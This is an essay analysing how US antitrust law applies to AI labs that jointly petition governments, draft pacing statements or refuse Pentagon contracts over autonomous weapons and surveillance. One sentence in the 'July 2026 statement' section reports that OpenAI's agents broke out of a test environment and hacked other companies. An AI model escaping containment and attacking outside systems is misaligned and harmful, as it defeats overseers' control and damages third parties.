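In 1980 nearly all electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside buildings, was made of steel. A company called Indian Head began selling plastic conduit and asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve it in the National Electrical Code. The Association was a private body with more than 31,500 members, but many state and local governments routinely adopted its code as law.

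Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the Association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest producer, brought 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The producers spent over $100,000 on fees and travel, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the new members how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in damages before trebling. The jury accepted that Allied Tube had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe, and scientists had some reason to worry that it might give off toxic fumes in a fire. The steel producers had also broken none of the Association's rules. The Supreme Court still ruled against Allied Tube, by seven votes to two, in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988).

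Allied Tube argued that influencing the code was the best way to influence the governments that adopted it. The Court accepted that the company really wanted to affect legislation, but held that this was not enough for immunity. No government had given the Association official authority, and some of the people voting had a financial interest in keeping a competitor out. A company in that position has no antitrust immunity for the effect a private standard has on the market apart from any government's adoption of it. Justice Byron White dissented, objecting that people who help write safety codes could now face antitrust suits.

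The decision leaves companies free to argue for a standard. Allied Tube went wrong by stacking the vote, but the Court said it could have presented evidence to the Association, lobbied every state legislature and paid for a publicity campaign.

If AI labs write a safety standard together and hope that Congress will adopt it, they should expect antitrust immunity for asking Congress for the law, but not for voting on the standard or applying it to each other's models. The Supreme Court has noted that standards can help competition if experts judge the technical merits and the procedures keep interested companies from biasing the result, so a standards body in which the largest labs have most of the votes would be a poor choice.

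### Who causes the harm?

Companies that ask for government action are not liable under antitrust law for harm that the action causes, but they can be liable for harm caused by their own agreement, even if the agreement is meant to bring about a law.

In *Allied Tube*, the Court explicitly rejected any rule under which competitors could restrict output and claim antitrust immunity because they wanted to draw attention to their industry's problems and "spur legislative action". A coordinated pause in AI training meant to persuade Congress that the danger is real fits that description. The Court also denied immunity in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) to a group boycott intended to win higher fees from a city government.

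Suppose several labs, with a combined 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month, ask Congress on 1 January to require three months of testing before each new model. They also agree to start holding back models immediately. Congress passes the law, which takes effect on 1 March. If the delay makes the subscriptions worth 5% less, the subscribers lose $10 million a month.

- The January and February losses come from the labs' agreement. They total $20 million, or $60 million after trebling.
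- The losses from March onwards come from the law, and the labs owe nothing for them.

The new law does not immunize the earlier agreement. *What Encompasses Petitioning?*, a chapter on the boundaries of petitioning immunity, explains that the immunity does not apply retroactively to anticompetitive conduct that took place before the government's approval.

The focus on causation can protect some unattractive behaviour. In a case the Justice Department described in a brief to the Supreme Court, the plaintiff alleged that its opponents had made false statements and boycott threats to a state agency, which then denied the plaintiff a certificate it needed to enter the market. An appeals court ruled for the opponents because the agency's decision caused the loss, though an actual boycott would have been much harder to defend.

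### Appeals to the public and to foreign governments

A petition can be protected even if companies do not address it to an official. The railroads' speeches, circulars and magazine articles were mostly aimed at the public, and the Court protected them because they were part of an effort to change the law.

Antitrust immunity for petitioning the government does not cover a statement that asks the government for nothing, but such a statement may still be lawful. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates published *We Must Act Now*, warning that governments and businesses must prepare for the economic effects of AI. The signers included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and former Google head Eric Schmidt, according to CMS (2026). A warning to businesses is not a petition, but people who only share an opinion have not agreed to restrain trade, so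 they have little need for immunity.

The First Amendment does not protect an unlawful agreement just because the parties put it in writing or publish it. The Supreme Court repeated this point in *California Motor Transport*, quoting an earlier case about union picketing. Labs that jointly announced a price could not defend the announcement as free speech.

The immunity is less certain for petitions to foreign governments, partly because judges have never settled its basis. *The basis of the Noerr-Pennington doctrine* collects scholars' complaints that the Supreme Court has not made clear how much of the doctrine depends on the Constitution and how much on the Court's reading of the Sherman Act. The immunity may cover only petitions to American officials if it rests on the First Amendment, but there is less reason to limit it that way if it comes from the idea that the Sherman Act does not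 regulate politics.

Courts have disagreed about whether the antitrust immunity for lobbying covers petitions to foreign governments. In 1971 a federal trial court in California refused to apply it in *Occidental Petroleum v. Buttes Gas & Oil*, a dispute over oil rights in the Persian Gulf, because it thought lobbying a Gulf ruler had little in common with American democratic politics. The Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Texas, extended the immunity to foreign petitions in *Coastal States Marketing v. Hunt* (1983). The Justice Department and the FTC said in their 1995 guidelines on international enforcement that they would treat foreign and domestic petitions alike, but the guidelines do not bind private plaintiffs.

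Labs that want an international agreement on pacing would be safest asking the US government to negotiate it. A joint letter to the Chinese or British government would probably also be lawful if it contained only a request, but the labs could be less confident that a court would dismiss an antitrust suit over it early. A letter to the EU would also have to comply with EU competition law.

### The July 2026 statement

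The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked other companies. The signatories, employees of competing labs, warned that AI research might soon become automated and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

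They did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and they did not promise to do anything themselves.

A first-day copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The number passed 1,300 within a week, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, but also recruiters and a content producer. SpaceXAI was absent.

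OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Their involvement makes the statement look more like a joint petition by competitors, which *Noerr* still protects.

The immunity should also cover drafting a petition together, since companies cannot petition jointly without discussing what to ask for. It would not cover an agreement about training schedules that the companies made during a call about the petition.

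The subscribers in *Buist* quote this statement's line about competitive pressure. That line is fair evidence of a motive to coordinate, but it is poor evidence that anyone had done so, because the signers also wrote that the world lacked the tools to coordinate. One signer, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, commented that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues.

Labs also lobby separately and against one another. Earlier in July, other companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, in which its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on companies that copy American models on an industrial scale, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Such a crackdown would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors, but antitrust law allows Anthropic to ask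 for it, alone or with others.

Amodei has since gone further and proposed five principles for AI legislation, which are listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They include outside evaluators inside the labs and a speed limit to keep AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. If OpenAI and Google joined him in asking Congress for that speed limit, the request would be immune from antitrust liability, even though the law might hold back their products more than anything the subscribers allege in *Buist*. The immunity would not cover an agreement among the companies to obey the limit before Congress passed it.

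AI companies, executives and investors also fund political committees. Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes much state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which favours stronger safeguards. Competitors can generally pool money to elect sympathetic legislators without violating the Sherman Act, though they must follow campaign finance law. In *Omni*, the billboard company kept its immunity despite its campaign contributions. But donors would have no protection if they used a committee's meetings to agree on release dates.

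### Employees, executives and unions

An engineer at Google who signs a petition does not commit Google to anything, but Dario Amodei, as Anthropic's CEO, can commit his company. His signature on a joint promise could therefore be evidence that Anthropic had made the promise. If he signs a request to the government, he commits Anthropic only to making the request.

Job titles are not always decisive, because courts also consider what authority a person appears to have. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers used a professional society's letterhead to suggest that a competitor's boiler device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society liable because outsiders had good reason to think the volunteers spoke for it. A head of safety who writes to counterparts at other labs about when "we" will release a model could create a similar problem for their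 employer. Employees who sign a letter personally should say so, use private email accounts and leave out their employer's plans.

Employees might want to do more than sign a joint letter. For example, researchers at four labs might jointly refuse to work on AI systems that design their successors. Because the researchers sell their labour to competing employers, their refusal could itself be a restraint of trade. They would probably rely on the labour exemption, a set of federal statutes that lets workers organise and strike without violating the Sherman Act.

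As the Supreme Court discussed in *Pennington*, a union keeps its antitrust exemption only while it acts in its own interest and does not combine with employers to restrain competition. It may demand the same wages from every company and sign one wage agreement with several employers together. But if it promises one group of employers that it will impose particular terms on their competitors, it loses the exemption, and the employers are liable too. A researchers' union could ask every lab for the same safety conditions, but it could not agree with Anthropic to impose Anthropic's conditions on Google.

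Whether the exemption applies also depends on the subject of the demand. The Court said that a union could not defend an agreement setting the price of coal, because it would directly affect customers and give the miners only a hope of better wages. A demand for safe laboratories or the right to refuse dangerous work is close to an ordinary working condition, but a demand that no lab release a new model before June looks more like an agreement on coal prices, and the exemption may not cover it.

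### A draft letter

Suppose that the heads of four labs plan to send Congress the following letter. Northgate is an imaginary competitor that has not signed.

| Draft sentence | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. We believe that AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human control. | Protected | It supports a request to Congress |
| 2. We ask Congress to require independent safety tests before any developer releases a new model. | Protected | Any restraint would come from the law |
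| 3. We ask Congress to exempt safety agreements between developers from antitrust law. | Protected | Companies may ask for an exemption, even a self-serving one |
| 4. Until that law passes, none of us will release a model more capable than those now on sale. | Unprotected | The companies are restricting output themselves |
| 5. Each of us will withhold any model that scores above 60% on our shared biological weapons test. | Unprotected | It is an agreement on when to release products |
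| 6. Northgate ignores these dangers, and hospitals should stop buying its models. | Doubtful | It mixes political criticism with an appeal to a rival's customers |

The first three sentences need only a little care. If the companies shared confidential results from unreleased models to form their view of the risk, a plaintiff could challenge that exchange separately. A plaintiff might also quote the companies' request for an exemption against them, as the subscribers in *Buist* did with Amodei's.

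The fourth sentence can become a request: "We ask Congress to act by June and, in the meantime, to bar all developers from releasing models more capable than those now on sale." The fifth can become a proposal: "We suggest that the law prohibit the release of any model that scores above 60% on this test unless a regulator approves its safeguards." Congress would impose the limit in both cases, and the limit would also bind Northgate.

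The sixth sentence is harder to classify. In *Noerr* the railroads attacked the truckers harshly, but there was no finding that the railroads had directly tried to persuade anyone not to deal with the truckers. The labs could write: "Northgate released its latest model without publishing any safety tests, and Congress should require it to publish them." If the accusation is false, Northgate may be able to sue for defamation, which has its own rules.

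The new wording will not help the four companies if they have already agreed privately to hold back their models. A court would look for that agreement in their messages and meetings, and the letter might help explain it.

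## Shared negotiating positions and collective refusals to deal

The US government buys AI as well as making laws about it, so competing labs may have to negotiate with it as a customer. They can jointly urge it to put safety limits in its contracts, but they cannot legally agree to withhold their services until it does. This distinction comes from a Supreme Court case about criminal defence lawyers. It became relevant to AI in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes and employees of rival labs urged their own companies to refuse as well.

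### The lawyers' strike

In the early 1980s the District of Columbia paid private lawyers to defend people who could not afford their own. About 100 lawyers took most of the appointments and earned almost all their income from them. The city paid $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work, the most a federal cap allowed. Bar groups had complained about the rates since 1975, and in 1982 they began lobbying for at least $35. In August 1983 the mayor told the lawyers' association that he sympathised but had no money.

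About 100 of the lawyers then met and resolved to take no new cases after 6 September unless their pay rose, and most of them signed a petition saying so. About 90% of the regulars stopped taking new cases at the deadline. The public defenders were soon overwhelmed, and few other lawyers offered to help. Within ten days, senior figures in the court system believed the system was close to collapse. The mayor offered $35 an hour for all work immediately and promised to support a later rise to $55 in court and $45 outside it. The lawyers accepted on 19 September, the city council passed the $35 rate the next day, and the lawyers went back to work on 21 September.

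The FTC charged the association and four of its officers with fixing prices and organising a boycott. The lawyers had a good public-interest argument, because better pay would attract more lawyers, who could each take fewer cases and defend their clients better. An FTC administrative judge found the allegations true but dismissed the case because city officials seemed to think the boycott had done some good. The FTC's commissioners overruled him. They found that the old rates had attracted enough lawyers, and that the city would now have to spend an extra $4 million to $5 million a year. The city's entire bill for these lawyers in 1982 had been about $4.6 million.

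In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against the lawyers because they competed with one another for appointments and had agreed to stop supplying their only customer until it paid more. It did so even though it assumed that the old rates were unreasonably low, that clients were now better represented, and that the city would not have raised the rates without the boycott. As in the engineers' case, the Court refused to consider whether the price was fair or the cause was good.

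The lawyers claimed petitioning immunity because they wanted the council to pass a law. But in *Noerr* the truckers' losses would have come from the laws the railroads sought. Here the boycott itself did the damage before any new law passed, and the new law ended the boycott. The Justice Department had argued that *Noerr* covers only the lawful means of publicity and persuasion that every citizen can use. The Constitution fully protected the lawyers' lobbying and publicity, and the FTC's order left them free to continue both.

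The lawyers also argued that the boycott was a form of speech. The appeals court partly agreed in *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association v. Federal Trade Commission*, and told the FTC to prove that the lawyers had market power before condemning a boycott with a political message. The Supreme Court reversed this part 6–3. It pointed out that every boycott has a message, since the participants must at least tell the target what they want. It compared the per se rule to a ban on stunt flying over crowded areas, which applies to skilled pilots as well as bad ones.

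Justice William Brennan dissented on this point. He thought the city might have given in because the lawyers had persuaded people, and that the FTC should have had to show that the lawyers had the economic power to force the city to give in. His approach would help a few minor labs more than the leading ones, because the leading labs could hardly deny that the Pentagon would struggle to replace them all.

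### Boycotts that the Constitution protects

In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, boycotted white merchants. They had given local officials and businesses a list of demands for equal treatment, including desegregated schools and the hiring of Black police officers, and had not received a satisfactory answer. The merchants sued, and a state court awarded them more than $1.2 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), the Supreme Court overturned the award and held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott.

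The defence lawyers relied heavily on this decision, arguing that they too were defending constitutional rights, in their case their clients' right to a lawyer. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because the boycotters in Mississippi were customers who wanted equal treatment and had no business that would profit from weaker competition, while the lawyers were competitors who wanted higher fees for themselves, whatever their other motives.

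A boycott can also be lawful when it aims to influence a legislature. In the late 1970s the National Organization for Women urged groups not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. Missouri sued because its hotels and restaurants were losing business, and a federal appeals court held in *Missouri v. National Organization for Women* (1980) that the Sherman Act did not apply. The organisation did not compete with any business in Missouri's tourist trade.

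A boycott can be illegal even if its participants gain nothing from it. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court held in *Longshoremen v. Allied International* (1982) that they had broken labour law and that the First Amendment did not excuse them, even though their motive was political.

A joint refusal by AI labs to work on mass surveillance would fall somewhere between the Mississippi boycott and the lawyers' strike. The labs would be competitors, like the lawyers, but they would be asking for a limit on how the government uses their product rather than for more money. They could say they were defending the privacy of people who have no part in the negotiation.

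This argument is difficult to make because of a footnote in the lawyers' case. The Court warned that protecting every boycott based on sincere constitutional concerns would let government contractors in nearly all areas avoid antitrust law "on the basis of their own theory of the government's obligations". Labs that jointly refused to sell until the Pentagon accepted their view of the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and surveillance, would fit that description fairly closely.

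A lab that refuses alone may lose its contract to a competitor. If all the labs refuse together, each can hold to its principles without that risk. A court could count this against them as an economic advantage, even if none of them asked for a higher price.

### Does lobbying a buyer count as petitioning?

Some courts have held that *Noerr* does not apply when companies deal with the government as a customer. The best-known example is *Whitten v. Paddock Pool Builders* (1970), in which a maker of swimming pool equipment pressed public bodies to write specifications that favoured its products. The federal appeals court in Boston held that trying to sell to officials who must follow competitive bidding rules is ordinary business, not political activity.

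Other courts have rejected this "commercial exception". In *In re Airport Car Rental* (1982), smaller car rental companies accused larger ones of conspiring to keep them out of airports, partly by lobbying the public authorities that ran the terminals. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the lobbying was immune even though the authorities were acting commercially. *Pennington* supports this view. The coal companies and the union in that case had also lobbied the Tennessee Valley Authority about how it bought coal, and the Supreme Court treated that as petitioning too.

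The Supreme Court has not settled the question. In *Omni*, it mentioned a "possible market participant exception" to the separate immunity that protects state and local governments, but did not decide whether the exception exists. The lawyers' case also left the question open, because the lawyers lost for withholding their services, not for lobbying a customer.

A clear rule against immunity would be hard to apply to AI, because the Pentagon makes policy partly through what it buys. A ban on fully autonomous weapons in every AI contract would be both a purchasing term and a decision about how the United States fights wars. Labs that jointly seek such a ban would be safer requesting a published policy for all suppliers than discussing the terms of a contract they are all bidding for. Even if a court recognises the exception and the labs lose immunity, a plaintiff would still have to prove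 an agreement that unreasonably restrained trade, and a joint letter making a request that the Pentagon is free to ignore restrains trade very little.

### The general law of group boycotts

A group boycott is an agreement between competitors not to deal with someone, or to deal only on common terms. Courts once condemned most group boycotts per se, but the Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops in the north-western United States jointly owned a wholesaler and shared its profits. In 1978 they expelled one shop without a hearing or an explanation. The shop could still buy from the wholesaler but no longer got a share of the profits.

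The Court declined to apply the per se rule. Buying together can make small shops more efficient, and a buying group needs some membership rules. The per se rule was meant mainly for companies that cut a competitor off from supplies or customers it needed. For the rule to apply, the expelled shop would have to show that the wholesaler had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete.

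This decision helps labs that run a testing body or share threat reports, because they may have to exclude a member that leaks confidential information. It would give less protection to a group that controlled the only safety certificate that hospitals trusted and denied it to a start-up without good reason.

Labs that jointly refused to sell to the Pentagon would be boycotting a customer. In FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to dentists who jointly refused to give insurers X-rays. It applied the per se rule to defence lawyers in FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association, but stressed in a footnote that they had fixed prices as well as organised a boycott. Labs could therefore argue that a joint refusal over surveillance, with no demand about price, should be judged under the rule of reason.

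In the 1920s, ten film distributors that together handled about 60% of the films shown in American cinemas agreed to deal with cinemas only under a standard contract. One clause required disputes to go to arbitration, and the distributors enforced the outcome together. In *Paramount Famous Lasky v. United States* (1930), the Supreme Court accepted that arbitration might suit the film business but still struck down the arrangement, because cinemas could no longer get different terms from different distributors. An AI lab may insist on any safety clause it likes in its own contracts, but an agreement among rival labs to insist on the same clause would resemble the distributors' arrangement.

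### Advertisers and objectionable content

Two disputes over advertising tested whether companies can act together when they object to what someone else publishes. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media to help companies keep their advertisements away from harmful content. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X, many large advertisers left or spent less. X sued the federation and several of its members in Texas in August 2024, alleging an unlawful boycott that had cost it billions of dollars. The federation closed the alliance within days, saying it lacked the money to continue.

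X later added more defendants, including Lego, Nestlé and Shell, and dropped Unilever after reaching an agreement with it. The advertisers said that each had decided for itself whether X suited its brand, and that Musk's changes had given them plenty of reasons to leave. They argued that X was using the lawsuit to try to win back customers it had lost in the market. Several also argued that a Texas court had no jurisdiction over them.

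In March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case because X had not shown the kind of injury antitrust law exists to prevent. Customers had taken their money elsewhere, and X had not explained how this harmed competition between platforms. No appeals court appears to have ruled on the dismissal.

The FTC took a stricter view of similar conduct when Omnicom, an advertising company, bought its competitor Interpublic. The FTC alleged that the deal would leave fewer large agencies, making it easier for them to agree on which publishers to avoid. An order that became final in September 2025 bars Omnicom from agreeing with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Omnicom can still follow each client's instructions about where that client's own advertisements run. Because Omnicom settled, no court decided whether the FTC was right about the danger of a boycott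 or had the power to impose such terms.

Labs should be careful about relying on the advertisers' success. X could look for replacements among thousands of advertisers, but the Pentagon can choose from only a few frontier labs, so an agreement among them would limit its options much more. The Omnicom order binds only one company, but its distinction between a single client's decision and a policy agreed among competitors applies equally to AI contracts.

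### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military customers and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

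Dario Amodei gave technical reasons for both limits. He did not think Claude was reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its models and had no technical means of stopping a use it disliked. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

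On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which keeps a company out of sensitive military contracts, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised these concerns. Anthropic refused two days later.

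Employees of two competitors, Google and OpenAI, sided with Anthropic in an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports. They accused the Pentagon of playing on each company's fear that its competitors would yield, and wrote that such pressure could succeed only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). Nearly 900 people had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2026) reported on it in March. More than 100 Google employees separately asked their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits, according to The Decoder.

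Sam Altman said that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). But on 27 February, the day of the deadline, OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon. The company published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the contract limits the monitoring of Americans' private information. OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance on 2 March.

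OpenAI says its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were because its models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems it controls, and some of its own staff have clearance to monitor the work. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes sceptics' speculation that the safeguards must be weaker than Anthropic's, since Hegseth had refused to give Anthropic the same thing. One reason for doubt is that a ban on autonomous weapons "where law or policy requires human control" depends on law and policy, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that did not.

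The other labs also signed separately. xAI had reportedly accepted an "all lawful use" standard a few days before Anthropic's deadline. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement discouraged mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

### No sign of a joint refusal

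This record does not show that the labs agreed to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and much of it suggests they did not. Anthropic refused and lost its contracts, and OpenAI announced a deal the same day, 27 February. In an internal memo from that day, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. An executive who had just agreed on a common position with a competitor would not usually write about it this way.

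Altman was expressing an opinion when he said OpenAI had the same red lines, and he did not promise to turn down a contract without them. OpenAI wrote that several other frontier labs "generally shared" its limits. A plaintiff could quote this as evidence of a common position, but the labs then accepted different terms at different times.

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic, but signed without waiting for the result. Asking the government for this carried less antitrust risk than agreeing with Anthropic beforehand that neither company would sign unless the Pentagon offered both the same terms.

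The employees came closest to proposing a joint refusal. If the leaders of Google and OpenAI had responded to the letter by promising each other to hold out, they would have made the same kind of agreement as the defence lawyers did in 1983. The letter is not evidence that they did. Its signers had no authority to commit their employers, and both companies later signed contracts.

Competitors and their staff could safely file court briefs supporting Anthropic, because petitioning immunity covers such briefs and nobody who signed them had to stop selling anything to the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed one in a personal capacity. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations filed a joint brief in April.

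### Where the litigation stands

On 27 February, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and has won one of the cases so far.

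In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the designation before her violated the procurement law it was based on, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

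The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found that Hegseth had acted within the law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court appears not to have decided.

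Neither case is about antitrust, but both affect labs' incentives. Even people who supported the Pentagon accept that a company may turn down government work, as Thayer (2026) does in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* while criticising Lin's decision. If the Washington ruling stands, however, a lab that insists on its own limits risks far more than one lost contract. Labs would then be more tempted to refuse as a group, despite the serious antitrust risk.

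### Three ways to reach the same limit

Suppose several labs want the Pentagon to agree that no AI model may choose and attack a human target without a person's approval. Each lab could negotiate for this limit on its own, the labs could ask Congress to impose it, or they could jointly refuse to supply the Pentagon without it.

| Route | Antitrust position | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab adopts the limit by itself | Lawful if each decides independently | The Pentagon can buy from a lab that has no such limit |
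| The labs jointly ask Congress to impose it | Immune | Congress may refuse or take years |
| The labs agree that none will sign without it | Group boycott, with a serious risk of liability | It works only if nearly all the leading labs join, which also makes the harm easier to prove |

Labs can act separately and still know one another's positions. OpenAI published some of its contract terms, and any other lab can read them and ask for the same or better. A lab can also announce its own limits so that its competitors, its employees and the public know where it stands. This would address part of the open letter's complaint without any agreement. But the law does not let a lab obtain a promise from its rivals that they will hold firm too.

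A request to Congress avoids that problem because a law would bind every supplier, including those that did not want the limit. The labs may campaign for it together and tell Congress what they think their models cannot do safely. They could also ask the Pentagon to put the same rule in all its AI contracts, though their immunity would be slightly less certain outside California. Neither request should include an agreement to withhold services until it is granted. The defence lawyers' request for higher pay was lawful, but the same sentence of their petition said they had agreed to stop work until they got it.

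If the labs did agree to refuse together, their best hope would be for a court to judge the agreement under the rule of reason. They could argue that such a boycott is novel, that it makes no demand about price, and that a supplier protects the quality of its product by refusing to sell it for a job it cannot do. Protecting quality is a good reason for one lab to refuse, but it does not explain why the lab needs a promise from its competitors.

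The government would reply that it had lost the ability to choose between suppliers with different terms. Hegseth's remark about his many other suppliers was a threat to Anthropic, but it was also a fair description of how competition is supposed to work for a customer. An agreement among all the leading labs would take that choice away. The labs would probably lose, because *Professional Engineers* would prevent them from defending the agreement on the grounds that autonomous weapons are dangerous. An agreement among a few small labs would be easier to defend and would hardly inconvenience the Pentagon.

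The United States could also sue as the customer. Under the Clayton Act it can recover triple damages, as a private plaintiff can, when an antitrust violation injures its own business or property, so the labs could owe three times whatever extra the Pentagon had to spend on a substitute.

Labs that lobby together while they negotiate separately have to keep the two activities apart. The people drafting a joint letter to Congress need to discuss what the law should say, and one of them might naturally ask whether the others would sign a contract without the clause. Each lab would learn from the answers how much it risks by holding out, and a plaintiff could use them as evidence that the labs had decided to hold out together. It would be safer if the drafters took no part in the Pentagon negotiations and did not know what their company would accept.

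## Agreements the government asks for or sponsors

Rival labs that coordinate at the government's request can still face an antitrust suit, because an official's encouragement rarely protects competitors who make an agreement. It usually takes a law to displace the Sherman Act, and the companies have to meet that law's conditions. In November 2026 Amodei described the second step of his pacing plan as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. By then six companies, including Anthropic, had signed a safety accord with President Trump.

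### The oil companies' buying programme

In the early 1930s new wells in East Texas flooded the American market with oil. Small refiners with nowhere to store their petrol dumped it on the spot market. This also lowered the major oil companies' prices, because their wholesale contracts followed the spot price.

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write codes of fair competition and exempted conduct under an approved code from antitrust law. In 1934 Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, who administered the oil code, asked an executive of Socony-Vacuum (later Mobil) to set up committees to end local price wars through cooperation. The major oil companies then arranged that each would buy surplus petrol from particular small refiners, and prices rose. The Supreme Court struck down the code system in May 1935, but the companies kept buying into 1936.

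The Justice Department prosecuted them for price fixing. They replied that federal officials had known about the programme and approved of it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of twelve companies and five individuals. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that officials might have "winked at" the programme, but nobody had obtained the formal approval that the 1933 Act required, and Congress had provided no other way to get immunity. Even a formal approval would have lapsed when the Act expired in June 1935. EU courts later took a similar view of a price agreement on French beef that a minister had encouraged.

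Official encouragement gives companies some practical protection. Prosecutors are less likely to charge them for doing what the president asked. If they do, a company can argue that the responsible officials misled it about what the law allowed, a defence the Supreme Court accepted in principle in a 1973 water pollution case. But subscribers and state attorneys general can still sue, and a new administration may disagree with the old one. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring an antitrust case, so they could bring charges over a September 2026 agreement until at least September 2031, more than two years after President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

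### When a state authorises an agreement

California once required its raisin growers to hand over about 70% of their crop to a committee that controlled its sale and kept prices up. If the growers had agreed on this among themselves, they would have broken the Sherman Act. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed the programme because the state had imposed it and nothing in the Act suggested that Congress meant to restrain the states. The Court also warned that a state cannot protect companies just by giving them permission to break the Act.

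*California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) set out a two-part test for when state policy exempts private companies from antitrust law. The state must clearly express a policy of displacing competition, and it must actively supervise the private companies that carry the policy out. California required wine wholesalers to charge the prices that producers had posted. Its policy was clear enough, but no official set the prices or checked whether they were reasonable. The Court held that the arrangement was essentially private price fixing under a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" and was not exempt.

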